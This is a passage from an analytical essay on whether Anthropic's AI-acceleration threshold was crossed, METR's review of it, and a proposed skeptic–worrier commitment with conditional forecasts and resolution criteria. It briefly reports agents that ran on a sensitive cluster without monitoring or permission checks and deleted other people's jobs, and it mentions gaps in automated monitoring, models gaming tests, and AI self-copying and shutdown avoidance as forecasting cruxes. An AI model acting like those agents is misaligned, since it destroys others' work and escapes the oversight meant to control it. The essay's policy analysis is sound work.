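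On the same figures, progress is about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would be without it. Benzinga describes Anthropic's August statement as also comparing research with AI to research without it. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore still have been true in October, when METR estimated that progress had doubled compared with the past. The two statements aren't quite comparable, though, because Anthropic referred to its research and METR to the improvement in Anthropic's models.

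Someone can therefore accept all of METR's central estimates and still reach either answer. Under Cotra's reading, the answer is "yes" if about 2 is close enough to count as a doubling. Under the stricter reading, it is "no" unless AI caused the whole increase. The policy's wording supports the stricter reading because it requires progress to be double both baselines. But a pace that is double what people could reach without AI must be due to AI, so under that reading the separate requirement about AI's contribution adds almost nothing. Anthropic could resolve the ambiguity by publishing a worked example with numbers.

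### Who decides, and what they have decided

Under the policy, chief executive Dario Amodei and the responsible scaling officer decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. McCandlish, a co-founder, is the responsible scaling officer, so his response to METR came from one of the two people who make that decision. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much". He didn't say in this statement whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company's formal position in early November was still that it might do so imminently.

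Neither METR nor Cotra can declare the threshold crossed. METR judged in its review that it was plausible, but not necessarily likely, that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15. Cotra judged in November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. She works at METR, but she wasn't involved in the investigation and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Anthropic's August statement and her conclusion could both be right if Anthropic was slightly below the threshold in July and above it by November.

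The wording also doesn't specify how confident Amodei and McCandlish must be that the pace has doubled. If a 40% chance is enough, Anthropic should probably have acted in the summer, but if they must be nearly certain, they can still wait, given METR's range of 1.3 to 3. People worried about self-improvement will want the lower standard because the warning is supposed to come early, while skeptics will want the higher one because false alarms are harmful.

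Reactions to METR's findings depended partly on what people had expected. Cotra called them the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his views, because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its safety report on Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He thought anyone who was shocked had previously made a mistake, including METR's own team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

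In August, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a company's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He wanted companies to honor their thresholds even when they thought a crossing shouldn't count. Anthropic's wording, "may imminently meet," let the company acknowledge the evidence without deciding whether the threshold had been crossed, though this doesn't confirm his prediction.

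### What happened to the duties

Anthropic must obtain outside review once it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. It had not announced that conclusion by early November, but it had voluntarily done something similar by giving METR the private August report and a great deal of other data. METR published its criticism almost twelve weeks after the public report appeared, whereas the policy gives a reviewer 30 days to comment. Anthropic could redact nonpublic information from the review.

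METR mostly meets the policy's requirement that a reviewer have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Chan and Huamani, it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies let it use their models for free, including for its own research and engineering. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have demanded an outside review of the August report, but The Next Web reported that it had not.

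Anthropic also plans to complete certain safety projects by the time its models reach the threshold. These include the security research, the logging of critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behavior, and an internal team that finds more ways around Anthropic's safeguards than the outside participants in its bug bounty program do. If the July models crossed the threshold, the deadline for this work passed before the August report came out.

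The projects were far from finished. Mowshowitz describes the progress in the August report as marginal. Anthropic's security standard still excluded attacks by states. The company logged most of its employees' use of AI, but its automated monitoring didn't cover everyone. In one case, an employee whose use wasn't monitored asked an agent to start other agents on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. These agents ran without monitoring or the usual permission checks, and staff noticed only when an agent deleted other people's jobs.

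In September, Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves AI. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) had reported in August that Anthropic was not broadly slowing its own development, though it planned to keep Model 2 for internal use. Internal use could still speed up Anthropic's research, which is the risk this threshold concerns.

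Declaring the threshold crossed probably wouldn't have forced Anthropic to stop. Anthropic has made two promises to delay. One applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, which would have been hard to show when OpenAI was close to reporting its first High rating for self-improvement. The other applies only if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures. If neither condition holds, Anthropic's leaders can cross the threshold, say so and continue, as long as they meet the remaining duties.

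Anthropic has since proposed giving outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company uses its computing power. This could shorten the delay between crossing the threshold and an outside judgment, which was a little over sixteen weeks for the July models. At double its earlier pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months.

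## Writing a commitment that skeptics and worriers can both sign

Anthropic's threshold didn't specify how to combine its two baselines, or how sure the company had to be before declaring the threshold crossed. More careful wording could have settled both points, but some researchers doubt that fixed criteria are a good idea. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the interviewees disagreed about red lines, limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Several of their objections also apply to milder commitments.

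### Objections to fixing the criteria

A company that knows how others will measure its models can train them to score well on that measure. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks favor tasks that are easy to specify, grade and optimize for, so scores can overstate how useful a model is in practice. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. The parties can reduce this problem by keeping the test tasks private and using several measures that are hard to train for together. A vague criterion would be even easier to game, because a company could meet or miss it by choosing a definition.

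An early definition may also be wrong. One researcher at an AI company expected any threshold set now to look "pretty silly" later, since AI might reach it without much consequence and a ban would then prevent useful work. That is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a commitment to admit an error or accept an outside review, because a false alarm would do little harm in those cases.

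Another company researcher objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. A commitment can still set a threshold on a gradual scale, just as doctors may call 38°C a fever although nothing special happens at that temperature. The threshold does harm if it hides how close a result was, as when Anthropic publicly reported that its research was "not yet" twice as fast while a private indicator stood at 1.97. The resolver should therefore publish the measurement as well as the answer.

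The hardest objection to meet is that a company judging itself has reason to delay announcing a milestone, since the announcement may bring new duties and alert competitors. Seventeen of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, so outsiders might not know what to ask about. One researcher called verification "a nightmare". Someone other than the company therefore has to decide whether it has reached the milestone, and the company has to face consequences if it withholds evidence.

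Skeptics and worriers already agree on much of this. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* is a joint essay by people from both camps. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect slower change, like that brought by electricity. All five want independent audits and stronger whistleblower protections, and think that rapid AI improvement in secret could be catastrophic.

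### Finding out where the two sides disagree

The essay grew out of the Georgetown workshop of July 2025, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Both camps thought AI might saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and nobody would have been very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. Participants could easily have written a bet on either question, but they would have learned almost nothing from it.

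Psychologists can find better questions through adversarial collaboration, in which scientists who disagree design a decisive test together (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes, 2025) tested three rival hypotheses about whether people's politics affect how rigidly they hold their beliefs. The collaborators had to agree on a measure of rigidity, and chose how little people changed their beliefs in response to evidence. They ran two studies with 6,181 people in total and preregistered both, recording the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance so that nobody could adjust them to fit the results.

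In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration on AI risk with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worrier spent 31. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would be settled by 2030.

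The two groups learned to summarize each other's arguments well but hardly converged. The worriers' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical worrier by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

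This is discouraging, but a test in 2030 would come long before much of the period in which a catastrophe by 2100 could happen. The institute also pointed out that if a single question could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The worriers' best questions were about progress in making AI safe, while the skeptics' were about whether AI would seek power or help create lethal technologies.

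Two other findings are more encouraging. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with prominent supporters and critics of AI, supports the institute's finding that the two sides disagree mainly about forecasts and cause and effect, and less about moral values. Evidence can at least bear on forecasts and causal claims. The institute also found that both groups would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, so a skeptic's public concession could persuade other skeptics more than the test result would.

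In Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so neither skeptics nor worriers can simply defer to a more accurate group.

### Writing down what each answer would mean

The parties can preregister their conclusions as well as their test. Each writes a conditional forecast, which gives the probability they will assign to some later event if a criterion is met and the probability they will assign if it is missed.

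Suppose the later event is that, in some year before 2033, AI progresses as much as it would in five years at the 2025 pace. The worrier gives this a 50% chance and the skeptic 5%. They want to know how much they would learn from a test of whether improvement sustains itself.

| | Chance that the test is met | Forecast if met | Forecast if missed | Forecast now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
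| Skeptic | 10% | 32% | 2% | 5% |

Each person's two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each result is, must average to their current forecast. For the worrier, 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%. Someone who plans to become more confident whatever the result will fail this check, so the two sides can't both claim the same result as support. The two sides may still disagree afterwards. If the test is met, the skeptic's forecast rises sixfold but remains 48 points below the worrier's.

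*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, used conditional forecasts for a trial of whether AI helps beginners do lab work that could be used to reconstruct a virus. Before the results came out, 77 forecasters predicted them and estimated how the results would affect the risk of a large human-caused outbreak. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with AI to complete all three main tasks, but only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with just the internet.

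Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of estimates became much narrower. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so the trial may not explain all of the change.

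### METR's pilot study

METR (2025) applied conditional forecasting to faster AI research in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey included ten superforecasters and eight experts, five of whom had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research. The two groups were 12 percentage points apart on the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, but only 2.5 points apart once they assumed that AI would outdo people at month-long research projects.

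Both groups thought progress in post-training methods was much more likely to speed up than growth in computing power. One participant expected a model to do well on day-long research tasks partly through "training to the test", even if its developers didn't intend that.

The groups disagreed under a different assumption, that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the experts in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more skeptical. Those superforecasters may have doubted the panel's judgment, or doubted that replacing researchers would cause that much acceleration.

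The groups disagreed most about what acceleration would do to the world. They estimated the probability of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' medians were below 0.5% for all four, and the experts' were above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration would imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split.

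With only 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude, the medians could easily have come out differently. Still, the pattern is useful for anyone drafting a commitment. If a commitment covered catastrophes or energy use as well as the speed of AI research, the two sides would probably still be arguing after every criterion had been met.

### Three questions instead of one

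Part of the disagreement is about how automation works. Toner and colleagues describe four models that workshop participants had in mind, often without realizing that others had a different one. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of the research and each gain speeds up the next. In the "fizzle" model, AI also takes over the research, but capabilities level off early. In the "Amdahl's law" model, the parts of the research that AI can't do limit overall progress. In the "expanding pie" model, research may become very fast, but people keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do.

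A single question would lump some of these together. The table shows what each model predicts for three questions.

| Model | AI can do the research alone | Progress is much faster | The speed-up sustains itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fizzle | Yes | Perhaps for a while | No |
| Amdahl's law | No | No | No |
| Expanding pie | No | Probably | Perhaps |

The three answers aren't independent, so three yeses are not three separate confirmations of the worrier's view. The parties should therefore spend an afternoon writing a conditional forecast for each of the eight combinations of answers, to prevent a long argument later.

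### Rules for revision

Some part of any measure will probably fail. Test tasks may leak, models may reach the maximum score, or a company may change how it trains its models. Kapor and Kurzweil allowed changes to their Turing test rules only by mutual consent and for four stated reasons. This protects both sides, but the rules can't change if either one refuses.

A commitment about self-improvement could include a procedure for changing its terms. Either side may propose a change if tasks have leaked, if the test no longer separates strong models from weak ones, or if the measurement can no longer be made. If the other side refuses, each submits its own wording, and a neutral person picks one without altering it. An extreme proposal is likely to lose, so both sides have reason to be moderate. Neither side may propose a change once anyone has started collecting the relevant results. After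 a change, the resolver reports results under both the old and new wording for a year if the old test still works.

### A sample commitment

A skeptic, a worrier and an AI company could sign an agreement on January 15, 2027. The skeptic and the worrier would each name one member of a panel, and those two would choose a third. If METR agreed, it would run the tests and inspect the company's records. METR shouldn't be the only judge, because a skeptic might reasonably object that Cotra, who works there, has already published her view that AI is dramatically accelerating research.

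The automation criterion uses shadow evaluations, the method from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In a shadow evaluation, researchers review an agent's answer to the question from their own unpublished paper. Many forecasters expect AI to speed up research in a similar way, with people handing over whole projects and judging the results. The sample also includes projects in which the agents must choose the question themselves.

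The other two criteria measure how quickly the company reduces the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard. Using a similar measure, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months. The sample uses a more demanding standard than GPT-2, because methods that help a very small model may do little for a large one.

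| | Automation | Acceleration | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Agents attempt 60 research projects that company teams have just finished. They get the question for 30, and only the team's general goal for the other 30. | Days taken to halve the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed score on METR's private tasks | The same halving times, for three halvings in a row |
| Baseline | The team's own result, with the same budget | 240 days, the company's average in 2025, which METR confirms before anyone signs | The first of the three halvings |
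| Met if | Graders find the agents' result at least as useful as the team's in at least 15 projects of each kind | Two halvings in a row take 240 days or less in total | The third takes at most 85% as long as the first |
| Attribution | A project counts as a failure if a person gives the agents an idea or correction | AI accounts for at least half of the gain in research speed | METR adjusts for growth in staff and research computing |
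| Date | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2029 |
| Resolver | The panel, using three graders for each project | The panel, using METR's calculation | The panel, using METR's calculation |
| Access to evidence | Project files and complete agent logs | Training records, staff numbers, computing use and a trial of labor uplift | The same records for each halving |
| If met, the skeptic concedes | AI can do research without people, including choosing what to study | AI has made the company's algorithms improve at least twice as fast | Improvement is sustaining itself, at least for now |
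| If missed, the worrier concedes | AI research still needed people at the end of 2028 | Heavy use of AI had not doubled the pace by the end of 2028 | There was no sign of an intelligence explosion at this company by the end of 2029 |

The panel announces each answer within three months of the deadline. The answer follows the panel's best estimate, however wide the margin of error. There is no "undecided" range, because skeptics and worriers would then argue about results near the edges of that range.

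For each project, the skeptic and the worrier choose one grader each, and the third comes from the original team. The graders receive both results in the same format, and the two outsiders don't know which is which. With 30 projects of each kind, agents that truly match the team 40% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of passing both halves of the test, while agents that match it 60% of the time would have about an 82% chance.

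To estimate labor uplift, METR randomly assigns researchers to use either the company's current AI or its 2025 tools, so nobody has to work without AI. It then uses Greenblatt's formula for research speed, in which labor has an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. METR calculates AI's share of the speed-up once by adding AI before the extra compute and once by removing AI after the compute has been added, then averages the two results. In the earlier example, the shares are 38% and 71%, so the average is about 55%.

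The compounding criterion uses the same exponents to adjust for growth in staff and computing. If the company has 50% more research computing during the third halving than during the first, that alone would make research 1.2 times as fast (1.5^0.45). A third halving that took 100 days would therefore count as 120 days.

These records would include most of what Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, such as how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and AI. The company may redact its methods, but not the figures in the criteria. If a criterion is met, the company must open its safeguards to outside review within 30 days. It must also do so if it withholds the evidence, so it gains little by withholding it. In that case neither the skeptic nor the worrier has to concede anything, so the skeptic doesn't lose the argument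 because of the company's secrecy.

### Outcome one: automated research that slows down

In the autumn of 2028, agents match the company's teams in 20 of the 30 projects where they are given the question and in 19 of the 30 where they choose it themselves. The last two halvings took 100 and 119 days. Labor uplift is 8 and research computing has grown by half since 2025, so AI gets about 85% of the credit. The next two halvings take 141 and 168 days, and no later run of three halvings meets the compounding criterion.

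The answers are yes, yes and no, which fits the "fizzle" model. The skeptic concedes that AI can do the research and has more than doubled the pace, and the worrier concedes that there was no sign of an explosion. Without the agreement, both could have claimed to be right, the worrier by pointing to the agents and the skeptic by pointing to the slowdown.

### Outcome two: near misses and a surprising yes

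This time, agents match the teams in 21 of the projects where they are given the question but in only 14 of those where they choose it, one short of the automation criterion. Agents with a true match rate of 50% would still have about a 43% chance of scoring 14 or lower.

Three successive halvings take 125, 105 and 95 days. The first two total 230 days, so the pace has doubled. But labor uplift is 3, and research computing has quadrupled since 2025. AI's share of the gain is 34% by one calculation and 64% by the other. The average is 49%, so the company misses this criterion too. An uplift of 3.2 would have raised the average to 51%, and a trial of a few dozen researchers could not reliably distinguish an uplift of 3 from one of 3.2.

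Research computing grew by 25% between the first and third halvings, while staff numbers stayed the same. After the adjustment, the third halving counts as 105 days, 84% of the first. The compounding criterion is therefore met, but the other two are not. None of the four models predicts that combination.

The agreement still binds both people. The worrier has to concede the first two points and the skeptic the last, and both have to report the forecasts they wrote for this combination. But the skeptic can seriously object to the compounding result because, when agents do much of the work, additional chips can run more agents as well as more experiments, so an exponent of 0.45 understates the chips' contribution. With an exponent of 1, the third halving would count as 119 days, or 95% of the first, and the criterion would not be met. The worrier can reply that the skeptic signed the formula,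 and can also complain about losing a criterion by one project.

They could also dispute what the yardsticks measure. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may become very good at optimizing AI research without improving as much at other valuable work, so halving the cost of training to a fixed score might matter less than the worrier thinks. The automation test, on the other hand, might understate what agents can do, because it compares them with people on projects that people had already chosen, and agents might make faster progress on projects no human team would try.

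The criteria also don't measure whether people still understand the research. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal to check this by periodically testing what supervisors understand without AI's help, on the theory that oversight becomes meaningless below some level of understanding. A worrier who cares most about human control should ask for such a test before signing, because the revision rules don't allow a new criterion simply because one side later wishes it had asked for one.
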